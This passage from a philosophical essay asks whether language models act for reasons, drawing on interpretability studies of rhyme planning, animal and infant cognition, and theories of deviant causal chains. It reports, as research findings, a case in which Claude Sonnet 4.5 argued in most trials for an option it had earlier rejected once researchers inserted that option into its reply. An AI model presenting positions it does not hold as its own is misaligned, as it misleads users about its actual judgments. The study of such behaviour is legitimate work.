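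The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a similar example from the J-space, a small set of internal representations that stand for words a model is poised to say. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the researchers found "fight" in the J-space at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light" during the forward pass, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of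 "coming fight". The representation of the last word was therefore already affecting the model's choice of the word before it.

### Planning in other models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) bases its criterion for planning on the rabbit couplet. Under this criterion, planning requires an internal representation of a future token that is active early and influences all the tokens leading up to it. Studies of open models differ on how many of them plan.

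In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each rhyme family, they averaged a model's activity at the end of the first lines of couplets. They then used the difference between two families' averages to steer the model from one rhyme to the other. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the team steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In many models, the steering changed words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the team called implicit planning a universal mechanism.

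Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard by requiring that a model's representation of a planned word cause it both to write that word later and to write a context that suits it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. The largest model usually chose "an" correctly, but did worse when Hanna and Ameisen removed its features for the planned word. In couplets, steering could change the rhyme that larger models ended on, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest models.

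A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and they worked well on the largest models tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. When this activity was replaced with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B adopted the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, although this figure comes from only five pairs of poems. Around layer 30, a handful of attention heads, which fetch information from other positions, carried the rhyme to the line break. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

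These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues steered each model wherever steering worked best, which could be at the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there is rather like giving the model a first line with a different ending. A model that looks back for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line would then choose a different rhyme without planning. That does not explain why the words before the rhyme change, but Hanna and Ameisen found that such changes need not prepare for the new rhyme. The couplets are therefore good evidence of planning in Claude, but not in language models generally. Planning may be more common in the largest current models, since both of the stricter studies found more signs of it in larger models.

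### Getting back to the rhyme

Guidance requires both a target and the ability to correct course towards it. An archer aims an arrow, but nothing in the arrow corrects its flight if the wind picks up. To find out whether a model guides its line towards a rhyme, researchers would have to disrupt the line partway through and see whether the model adjusts its later words to reach the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen did something close to this, though for a different purpose. They took second lines that the Qwen models had written while steered towards a new rhyme, removed the last word, and had the models finish the lines without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. When finishing their own unsteered lines, they produced the original rhyme almost every time, but the team had selected poems that the models already rhymed correctly. The disturbance was also small,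 since the steered words had done little to favour the new rhyme.

Even so, the recovery makes sense given how these models find a rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that track the approaching line end make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. Such a model hardly plans, but it can still return to the rhyme, much as Al could bring a drifting car back into its lane without having planned his route. Guidance can therefore occur with little or no planning. To test whether the correction belongs to the model as a whole or only to a rhyming mechanism, researchers could ask for a couplet that deliberately doesn't rhyme. If the correction belongs to the whole model, the model should stop returning to the rhyme.

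The "green" injections in Claude interfered differently, by changing the target the model was writing towards. After a line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Any further check on whether the target rhymed was too weak to prevent this mistake, but the model may still be able to correct a line that drifts from its target.

### What later layers can correct

Within a forward pass, a later layer can offset what an earlier layer wrote to the record by adding to it, though it cannot send a correction back to the earlier layer. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer often compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that such self-repair is imperfect and comes partly from a step that rescales the record before the model computes its final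 scores. Rescaling is not guidance, because it strengthens whatever remains in the record, whether or not that leads to the right answer.

Lindsey's team found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that looks more like control. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default when a user asks a question. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because features associated with familiar people suppress this default. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default features stay active and the model says it cannot answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known people and answers, the model named a sport for Batkin.

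This circuit holds back a response that would often be wrong, but it can fail when a name is familiar. When researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name seems to have been familiar enough to weaken the default of not responding, even though the model did not know the answer.

If the circuit guided the model towards accurate answers, the lack of an answer should have restored the default. Instead, a familiar name seems to trigger the suppression whether or not the model knows the answer. This sequence of causes usually gives a good result, but it is not yet guidance. However, the researchers had to intervene quite strongly to change the model's behaviour, so they may have missed other mechanisms. The driver's braking also includes steps that correct nothing, which does not matter as long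 as some other process keeps the whole movement on course.

### Registering a conflict without correcting it

Correcting a mistake also takes more than detecting it. In one example, the workspace researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. If the model clearly preferred one option, they began its reply with the other option and let it continue. Immediately after the inserted choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. It was much weaker when they inserted the preferred option, a factual error such as the wrong capital city, or an implausible preference attributed to someone else. It was also much weaker in the base model, which had not gone through post-training.

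Despite this signal, in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. In another 11%, it ended its reply, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After the factual errors and implausible preferences, by contrast, it corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case and argued for the inserted claim only 3% of the time.

The model can therefore depart from words already in its reply, but it hardly ever did so when those words went against its own preference. Al's inaction was compatible with guidance because he was satisfied with the car's course and would otherwise have changed it. If an alarm sounded whenever the car drifted but had no connection to his hands on the wheel, it would give him no control. An outside observer could use the alarm to tell that the car was drifting, just as the researchers could use "BUT"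 to tell that something was wrong.

"BUT" might be an objection to the inserted option, or it might just reflect people's habit of mentioning the drawbacks of a choice after making it. If it only reflected that habit, it should have been about as strong when the researchers inserted the preferred option, and it was not.

A better defence of the model is that the conflict may have influenced it, but less strongly than its tendency to stay consistent with the start of the reply. A debater can argue well for a position she disagrees with while guiding every sentence. The model may likewise have guided its argument towards a conclusion the researchers had chosen. If so, it guided its text, but not according to the preference it had expressed earlier.

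### The dose case

The driver's braking easily meets Frankfurt's condition because it lasts a second or more and she can press harder or ease off throughout. In the dose case, the forward pass is over by the time the letter B appears. If the system allows only one token, no later pass can correct a mistake, such as the sampling step picking A by chance instead of B.

If the one-letter rule is only a request from the user, the model could break it to correct its answer. Its readiness to do so could count as guidance even when it answered B and had nothing to correct, just as Al's readiness counts while he coasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might well make the correction, since it usually did not defend factual errors researchers had inserted into its replies. But in the strict version of the case, where the model produces only one token, any guidance has to happen before the letter appears.

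People also do some things too quickly to correct. A quiz contestant hitting a buzzer cannot adjust the last few hundredths of a second of her movement, but she still acts. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues found that people could cancel a movement they were preparing until about a fifth of a second before it began. A defender of Frankfurt could therefore say that the contestant guides the movement while she prepares it, and look for similar preparation across a language model's layers during a single forward pass.

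Another workspace experiment suggests that a model can settle on a course before it produces a letter. The researchers showed the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and to reply with one character. At the end of the prompt, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the answer changed from repeating to switching, and vice versa. However, they did not test whether the model would return to its original course after a disturbance.

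Researchers could test this in the dose case by interfering with the record in a middle layer. Suppose B normally leads A by 6 points, and the interference would put A ahead by 2 if the later layers added only their usual amounts. In that case, B's probability would fall from over 99% to about 12%. If the later layers compensated by adding an extra 5 points for B, it would lead by 3, and its probability would recover to about 95%. Layers that only strengthened the leading letter would widen A's lead. The correction should also depend on the danger to the flatmate, so at 1,000 mg the later layers would instead counteract a push towards B.

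We have good grounds for saying that the driver's braking is an action in Frankfurt's sense, but without a result like this, we lack good grounds for saying the same of the one-letter answer. The answer might still depend on a reason. People believe things for reasons too, and a belief is not a movement that anyone has to steer. If the poisoning led the model to B the way evidence leads a person to a conclusion, the letter could express a conclusion based on a reason even if producing it was not an action.

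## Animals and infants: reasons without language

Frankfurt thought a spider guides its own legs when it walks, but he did not claim that it walks for a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether any creature without language can act for a reason. If a dog can have a reason it could never state, then the driver in the ball case doesn't need to put her reason into words to have it. Whether a model has reasons would also be a separate question from how well it explains itself.

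### Davidson's argument that belief needs language

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. He argues that thinking of something *as* a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and have leaves, and the dog's barking gives little sign of those.

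Davidson did not think this point alone shows that dogs lack beliefs. His main argument is as follows:

1. Whoever acts for a reason has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. To have that concept, it must grasp the difference between what it takes to be so and what is so.
4. It can grasp this difference only by communicating with others in a language.
5. Creatures without language therefore have no beliefs and never act for reasons.

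Davidson uses surprise to support the claim that believers need the concept of belief. Notes from the Wired, a blog, retells his example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty. The man is surprised only because he had the belief, and Davidson thinks his surprise also requires him to realize that the belief was false. Davidson links this to language because two speakers who talk about the same object can discover that one of them is wrong about it, and so acquire the idea of objective truth. He admitted that he could not prove this was the only way to acquire that idea, but he could not think of another.

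The appeal to surprise is the easiest part to doubt. A dog that finds its bowl empty at dinner time may stop, sniff around it and look up at its owner. This seems to require an expectation, a conflicting perception and some way to correct the expectation, but no thought *about* the expectation. According to Adina Roskies in *Davidson on Believers*, the argument is unsound on each reading of "concept of belief" and seems convincing only if one switches between them. Suppose the concept requires understanding that other people can believe falsehoods. Most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of this, yet they plainly have beliefs. If the concept requires only sensitivity to failed expectations, the dog may well have it without language.

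Another argument comes from Keil, who points out in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that reasons are answers to why-questions, and that animals neither ask nor answer such questions. On this view, a creature has reasons only if it can give them. But people often answer why-questions on behalf of others. If someone asks why a baby is crawling towards the sofa, her father can say that her ball rolled under it. Keil could reply that people also explain why a plant bends towards a window, although the plant does not bend for a reason. So anyone who claims that animals have reasons has to explain what the baby has that the plant lacks.

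### Hurley's islands of rationality

Susan Hurley offers such an explanation in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and a closely related chapter, *Making sense of animals*. She keeps two of Davidson's requirements, holism and normativity. Holism means that what an agent does depends on how its ends combine with what it perceives, so no stimulus always leads to the same response. Normativity means that the agent can make mistakes. Unlike Davidson, she denies that an agent needs language, the ability to interpret others or fully general concepts to meet these requirements.

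A thinker can detach a fully general concept from its setting and use it anywhere. Hurley imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A dominates C. The monkey uses this in dealing with the others, whatever its goal. Yet it might be unable to work out from the same kind of evidence about trees that tree A has more fruit than tree C. Hurley would say the monkey has reasons in its dealings with other monkeys, on what she calls an island of practical rationality.

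The requirement about mistakes is harder to meet. A thermostat adjusts its output to the circumstances, but if it overheats a room, nothing about the thermostat itself determines whether it failed to reach one temperature or succeeded in reaching another. Hurley thinks an animal can make real mistakes because its control is much more complex and because evolution has given its behaviour functions. A kitten that pounces on a dead leaf, for example, has failed to catch prey. She concedes that she has no conclusive argument for this. But language does not clearly help, because philosophers have not settled how even a speaker can misapply one rule rather than correctly follow another.

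Hurley illustrates her view with a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom Sarah Boysen had taught to use the numerals 1 to 4. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of sweets. The sweets in the dish she chose went to another chimpanzee, and she got the rest. She kept choosing the larger amount at well above chance, and so usually got less. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. She went back to choosing the larger amount when Boysen brought back the sweets.

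Hurley prefers the explanation that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she otherwise lacked. Another possibility is that Sheba knew all along what to do but could not stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Hurley cites a later experiment in which five chimpanzees chose between sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. If the problem were only temptation, the sweets should have been harder to resist here, because a numeral isn't tempting. Three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals, while the other two performed at chance. The result is suggestive, but five animals are too few to decide between the explanations, and Hurley does not rest her case on it.

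In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with Hurley that we should not simply divide creatures into intentional agents and stimulus-response machines. But he doubts that everyday psychological terms are right for describing the many ways animals control their behaviour. If he is right, whether Sheba had a reason may have no exact answer, even if we knew everything about how she chose.

### Glock and MacIntyre

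Hans-Johann Glock disagrees with Davidson about what reasons are. In "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009) and later work, he argues that reasons are facts, not states of mind. When a man takes an umbrella because it is raining, his reason is the fact that it is raining. An animal therefore needs no thoughts about its own mind to act for a reason. It has to act on the facts as it sees them, as a dog does when it runs to the door because its owner is outside. Glock's *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) distinguishes this ability from the capacity to reflect on reasons.

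Keil objects that the words "as it sees them" undo most of the change. A dog that hasn't noticed its owner's arrival won't act on it, so a dog that does act on it must somehow have taken the fact in, and Davidson would call that a belief. This seems right, so treating reasons as facts does not by itself avoid the argument that dogs have no beliefs. Glock also needs his earlier case, made against Davidson's arguments in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), that animals can have simple thoughts.

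McDowell would accept part of Glock's conclusion. *McDowell on rational animals* (2010) quotes his distinction between responding to reasons and responding to reasons "as such". An animal that runs from a predator responds to something that is in fact a reason to run, but McDowell reserves rationality in the traditional sense for those who can respond to reasons as such. Glock also denies that animals have the concept of a reason. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl 2021) argues that they do have it by Glock's own criteria for possessing a concept. According to Niederl's *Why did the chicken really cross the road?*, Maria Alvarez replied to Glock in 2022 that acting for reasons requires thought too complex for any non-human animal.

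Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) argues that dolphins pursue things that are good for them and have reasons for what they do in pursuing them. Dolphins hunt in groups, learn from one another and change their tactics to suit the fish. Unlike Davidson, MacIntyre thinks an animal without language already makes an elementary distinction between true and false when it corrects its behaviour in response to what it perceives.

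MacIntyre also argues from child development that small children must have some reasons before they learn to state and evaluate them, because the learning would otherwise be unintelligible. On his view, a child who is asked why she took her brother's cup can learn to answer "because I was thirsty" only if she already had a reason to report. Keil warns against such arguments in general, because abilities can develop gradually without being present from the start, just as some people are clearly bald even though no single hair marks the boundary. The child's thirst may have explained her behavior before it became her reason. MacIntyre's argument makes early reasons plausible, but we need experiments to find out what young children and animals respond to.

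### Apes and the empty cup

Josep Call (2004) tested 30 great apes, including chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Each ape faced two cups, one of which contained food. In the most important trials, the experimenter showed the ape only the inside of the empty cup, or shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes chose the other cup more often than chance, though they had neither seen nor heard the food. Control tests suggested that they were not just drawn to noisy cups or put off by cups that moved in silence.

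An ape that does this may be inferring that the food must be in the second cup because it isn't in the first, or it may just be avoiding a cup it knows to be empty and taking whatever is left. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) separated these explanations in a study of children. They hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The empty cup's partner must contain a sticker, whereas each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of containing one. A child who merely avoids the empty cup picks its partner one time in three. Children aged two and a half did no better than that, but children aged three to five chose the partner much more often. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) later reported that olive baboons could also solve a task of this kind.

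The simpler explanation of Call's result changes what the ape's reason is, but it does not obviously show that the ape has no reason. Avoiding a cup because it is empty makes good sense for a hungry ape. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó distinguish reflective from unreflective responsiveness to evidence and argue that many animals form and revise beliefs unreflectively. An ape that turns away from the silent cup would be a good example.

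### Jays that have been thieves

In the ball case, unlike the apes' task, the driver brakes for a child who may not exist. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton (2001) studied a possible parallel in western scrub-jays, which hide food and also steal what others have hidden. Each jay hid worms either alone or while another jay watched, and three hours later it could recover them in private. Jays that had stolen food in the past moved many of their worms to new places, but mainly when another bird had watched them hide the worms. Jays that had watched others hide food but had never stolen it moved hardly any of their worms.

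Emery and Clayton suggested that the former thieves used their own experience to anticipate theft. In 2012, Elske van der Vaart and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They built a computer simulation in which stress made a virtual jay hide more food. The virtual jay behaved much like the real birds, although it represented nothing about thieves. James Thom and Clayton (2013) then tested the model's assumption that stress increases hiding. They found no evidence for it, but they again found that jays preferred to move food that others had seen them hide.

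Even without the stress explanation, the jays might follow a rule such as "if watched, move the food later", which stealing from other birds somehow activates. Piero Amodio and colleagues (2021) also found little evidence that a related species, the Eurasian jay, considers what another bird can see or wants when protecting its food. The scrub-jays' behaviour is consistent with moving food because it might be stolen, but we cannot tell from it whether they represent a thief's intentions or only a risk to their food.

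### Infants and the lamp

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants a woman switching on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her holding a blanket around herself as if she were cold, while others saw her with the blanket around her shoulders and her hands free on the table. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free pressed the lamp with their foreheads, but only 3 of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied did so. The researchers concluded that infants copied the odd method when the woman seemed to have chosen it, and used their hands when she seemed to have used her forehead only because her hands were occupied.

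Norbert Zmyj and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in 12-month-olds, though not in 9-month-olds. Other researchers accept the pattern but explain it differently. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011), who included Bekkering himself, noted that infants rest their hands on the table when they lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads. The woman with free hands did the same, so the infants could match her movement to one they could make. Miriam Beisert and colleagues (2012) argued that a woman clutching a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. When they let infants get used to the blanket beforehand, the difference between the groups disappeared.

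These alternatives weaken the claim that infants judge whether someone else's action is efficient, but they do less to weaken the claim that infants have reasons of their own. An infant who presses the lamp with her hand may do it to make the light come on, whatever she thought of the woman's action. The original result would also prove little about the infant's own reasons, because working out why someone else did something is a different ability from acting for a reason.

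### Why fluency is weak evidence

Language models have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses from these animals and infants. A scrub-jay needs food, moves about, adapts its behaviour to changing circumstances, and undoubtedly starts things by itself, but it can't explain any of this. A model can produce a good explanation of nearly any choice, but it is doubtful whether it needs or wants anything, and many models act only when prompted.

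Studies of animals and infants therefore test whether a creature can have reasons without being able to give them. If the apes turn from the empty cup for a reason, then acting for a reason does not require language. Studies of language models address a different question, whether a system that gives reasons must also have them. Evidence that models do not act for reasons would not count against the apes, nor would showing that the apes act for reasons establish that models have needs.

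In the dose case, any explanation the model gives afterwards tells us little about why it answered B. Human writing contains countless explanations of why people should go to hospital after an overdose, so a model could produce one whatever led to its letter. Suppose a model that answered B because of the poisoning would mention it 99% of the time, and one that used a crude rule about large numbers would mention it 97% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after reading the explanation, put the chance that the poisoning moved the model at

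$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.97} \approx 50.5\%$$

The figures are invented, but the point holds whenever both kinds of model would explain themselves in nearly the same way. In the experiment where researchers put a choice into Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply, the model usually went on to defend that choice, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

Apes can't explain their choices, so researchers vary what the ape knows and add controls for simpler rules it might be following. The user could copy Call's controls by mentioning a large number that isn't a dose, such as by saying that his flatmate walked 8,000 steps today and took 1,000 mg of Tylenol. A model that only links large numbers and drug names with hospital would answer B, while one that responds to the danger of poisoning would answer A. Answering A would rule out one of the cruder explanations, which the model's later account of itself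 could not do, but it would not prove that the model has a reason.

### Does having reasons require initiative?

Even a model that passed such tests would act only when prompted. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that such a model could still respond to reasons. In animals, she says, the ability to plan rationally never occurs without the more basic ability to initiate action, because their ancestors had to find food and avoid predators long before any of them were capable of complex thought. Language models developed in an environment of human text and can analyse a problem at length without acting on it. She concludes that the link between initiating action and responding to reasons is an accident of evolution, not essential to responding to reasons. She also expects the link to return in models that run continuously and pursue long-term objectives.

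Sekatskaya takes a modest standard for responding to reasons from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The agent needs a mechanism that, in at least one alternative situation, would recognize a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. The model in the dose case appears to qualify, since it switches to A at 1,000 mg. But a crude rule about numbers would make the same switch, so whether the model qualifies depends on whether it recognizes the reason. Sekatskaya thinks models must evaluate reasons in context because their instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless often conflict, and no fixed rule could settle every conflict.

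Her argument that models show the two abilities to be separable works only if models respond to reasons. Keshet, who thinks that correlations govern what models write, would say that a model has only produced text *about* reasons, so the two abilities have not been separated. A narrower version of the argument doesn't need models. The driver brakes because a ball appears, and a witness in court speaks only when questioned, but both can act for reasons. A single act done for a reason therefore needs no initiative. These examples don't settle whether a system that never started anything could have reasons, because the driver and the witness both start other things.

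In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) think that such a system lacks more than initiative. They belong to a tradition that explains minds by how living bodies sustain themselves, and they set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). The way it sustains itself must determine what is good or bad for it (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with its environment and regulate them by its own norms (interactional asymmetry).

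A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the cell's parts and membrane. This makes sugar good for the bacterium and poison bad, and it swims accordingly. Human agency can also rest on a network of habits that sustains itself through a person's actions, so people can have goals beyond survival. A language model depends on people for its existence and upkeep, and on a training objective that people chose. Its output has no effect on whether it continues to exist. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools make a model more the source of its actions, but they deny that these additions give it norms of its own.

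Barandiaran and Almendros also cite models' failure to notice their mistakes unless somebody prompts them. This is less true now. Models that write reasoning text often correct themselves partway through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected or stopped after factual errors that researchers had inserted. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that training taught these models to make corrections without giving them anything to lose by being wrong. This answer would leave their main objection intact, because the objection is about where norms come from rather than how well a model performs.

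A bacterium meets Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions, but nobody supposes that it considers anything, even unreflectively, so the conditions are not enough for acting for a reason. It is less clear whether they are necessary. Hurley also explains the possibility of mistakes by something outside the agent, but she appeals to functions and does not require the agent to maintain itself. She had living creatures in mind, but if evolution can give a kitten's pounce a function, training might give a model's answers the function of advising people well. If the model answered A for 8,000 mg, its answer would endanger the flatmate but not the model. Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that the error was the model's own, while someone who extended Hurley's account to machines could call it a mistake if the model's control was flexible enough.

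## What separates acting for a reason from being caused by one

Davidson argued in 1963 that someone acts for a reason only if the reason causes her to act. Ten years later he described a case in which a reason causes the very behaviour it favours, but the person doesn't act for that reason. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. In the version retold in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025), this want and belief unnerve the climber so much that his hold loosens. He doesn't let go for a reason, because his grip fails and he doesn't really let go at all.

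The same thing could happen to the driver in the ball case. Suppose the ball makes her think of a child, and the thought startles her so that her leg jerks onto the brake. She wanted to stop for a child, and the thought of a child made her brake, but the movement was a reflex, so she did not act for a reason.

### Before and after the movement

In Roderick Chisholm's 1966 example, the problem arises later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man intends to kill his uncle and inherit his fortune. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew is acting the whole time. He drives on purpose and for a reason, which is to carry out his plan, but he does not kill his uncle for a reason.

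Philosophers call the climber's case basic deviance because the causal chain is abnormal between his attitudes and his movement. In the nephew's case, called consequential deviance, the abnormality lies between his movements and their further effects. Consequential deviance can also occur inside the agent's body. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* describes a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a useless drug. He does it so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. Although everything odd happens inside his body, his case is like the nephew's because he gave himself the injection on purpose.

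Jerome Shaffer dealt with the nephew by requiring that people also bring about the means they had planned. The nephew doesn't meet this requirement because he never planned a traffic accident. But no plan covers every detail. In another well-known case, a gunman's shot misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Keil points out that the gunman had no expectations about pigs, so strictly speaking nothing in his plan rules them out. Even when plans succeed, the details also differ from what people pictured, and nobody has a rule for how much difference is too much.

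A causal chain can also go wrong before the agent decides anything. Severin Schroeder (not the Schroeder who writes with Arpaly) gives an example in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions* (2019). A man mentions to an acquaintance that he might like to go cycling in the summer. The acquaintance tells him that the local bike shop is in trouble and persuades him to help by buying a bike there. His wish to go cycling caused the purchase, and the purchase serves that wish, but he bought the bike out of sympathy.

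The bike buyer case shows that a reason can cause a fully intentional act even though the person doesn't act for that reason. Philosophers designed most repairs to the causal theory for the link between an intention and a movement. For the dose case, the main question is whether those repairs also work for the link between a consideration and a choice.

### Leaving no gap

The climber's nerves come between his attitudes and his movement, so one obvious repair is to require a direct causal link. Myles Brand proposed in 1984 that a mental state must directly cause the start of the bodily process. He called this proximate causation. Alfred Mele developed a related idea for proximal intentions, which are intentions to do something now. He imagined agents who can act only when acquiring such an intention starts the signals to their muscles, and whose motor system shuts down if anything interferes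 with its normal guidance. Nerves could not make such an agent drop his partner. According to Keil, Mele left open whether humans are like this.

Brand's condition correctly excludes both the climber and the startled driver. But it also excludes many people who act normally, because time and other events usually separate an intention from a movement. Bishop also doubted that the condition makes sense. If a causal process is continuous, it has no neighbouring stages, just as a line has no neighbouring points.

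The climber might also panic later, after he has decided to let go and his fingers have started to open. If feeling them move makes him panic and lose his grip, Mele denies that he drops his partner intentionally, because the rest of the movement does not directly continue what he began. That seems right, but it relies on a distinction between continuing a movement and interrupting it, which we cannot draw just by requiring that there be no gap. Chen (2025) similarly argues that a causal theory cannot rule out accidental success even if it adds motor representations, which stand for the movements a person is about to make.

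A transformer does have neighbouring stages, since each layer works on what the previous one produced. But a representation of poisoning can count as the model's reason without appearing in the last layer. The layers after it may be working out which option fits it, so we need to know what those layers do rather than how many there are.

Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave it to neurophysiology to distinguish deviant causal chains from normal ones. Keil replies that physiologists could not sort the chains until somebody had told them which cases were which. Researchers who study the insides of language models have the same problem, because they can trace a route from "8,000 mg" to B in detail without learning from the trace alone whether it is the right kind of route.

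### Sensitivity to content

Panic would still have opened the climber's hand if he had intended to open it one finger at a time. John Bishop therefore required the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something different, within a reasonable range, her behaviour would have differed to match. The startled driver also fails this test. If she had thought that only swerving could save the child, her leg would still have jerked onto the brake.

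A simple version of the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the climber lets go on purpose, but a device in his glove would have forced his hand open at that moment whatever he intended. The device did nothing, so it should not affect our judgment of him. Bishop's condition lets us ignore the device because it applies to the mechanism that actually produced the movement.

In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke put the idea in terms of what he called differential explanation. One fact differentially explains another if the laws behind the explanation make the second a function of the first. The expansion of a heated rod is a simple illustration:

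$$\Delta L = \alpha L_0 \, \Delta T$$

Here $L_0$ is the rod's original length, $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature and $\alpha$ is a constant for the material. The rise in temperature explains both why the rod lengthened and by how much, since twice the rise gives twice the extra length. A fuse, by contrast, melts at any current above a certain level, and looks much the same afterwards whether the current was slightly or far too strong. The panicking climber is like the fuse, whereas someone who opens his hand on purpose is more like the rod, because his intention determines how his hand moves.

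A climber's nervousness might make his hand tremble open exactly as far as he meant to open it. How far his hand opens then varies with his intention, but he still seems to be losing his grip. A defender of sensitivity can reply that it matters how far the match extends. If his nervousness would also have tightened his hand whenever he meant to tighten it, or lifted a single finger when he meant to lift one, it begins to look like an unusual way of controlling a hand. The example is therefore a stronger objection to sensitivity when the match covers only one kind of movement.

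Keil objects that what *would* have happened is not among the causes of this particular movement, so it has no place in Davidson's theory, which works with single events that cause one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep Davidson's definition as it was, and a reason for everyone else to change it. The repair's reliance on what would have happened also makes it attractive for studying models, because researchers can rerun the same model with a different prompt, while nobody can put the climber back on the rope in the same state.

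### When someone else is part of the chain

Peacocke himself thought of a case that sensitivity does not exclude. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce exactly the movements the patient intends. Even so, the neurophysiologist decides how the patient moves. Peacocke therefore stipulated that the causal chain from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions.

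*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* criticizes this stipulation as arbitrary and contrasts the case with one of Bishop's, in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The causal chain there also runs through another person's intentional action, yet the patient moves her own arm.

Bishop explained the difference by feedback. When people move an arm, information about its position returns to the brain, and they use it to adjust the movement. When the assistant holds the patient's wires, this feedback reaches the patient, but in the other case it goes to the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore added that any feedback must return to the agent. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient, so that both have it, without giving the patient back control of his arm.

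In the dose case, the model gets no feedback from its letter, so Bishop's added condition doesn't apply. This gives Bishop's account an advantage over Frankfurt's, which has difficulty with anything too brief to correct.

Buckareff argues that a second agent can also undermine a decision. In an example from Derk Pereboom, Professor Plum murders Ms White. Just before Plum deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, which ensures that he will decide to kill her. Pereboom argues that Plum acts intentionally but isn't responsible. Buckareff thinks that Plum does not even act intentionally, because the process leading to his decision runs through agents who can ensure the result they intend.

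I doubt this holds for every kind of interference. If a practical joker convincingly tells the driver that there is a child behind a parked car, she still brakes for a reason, even if he was sure she would. Buckareff can answer that the joker works through her ability to judge what people tell her, whereas the neuroscientists bypass it. But then whether she acts for a reason depends on which of her abilities are at work, not simply on whether somebody else is part of the causal chain.

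### Competence

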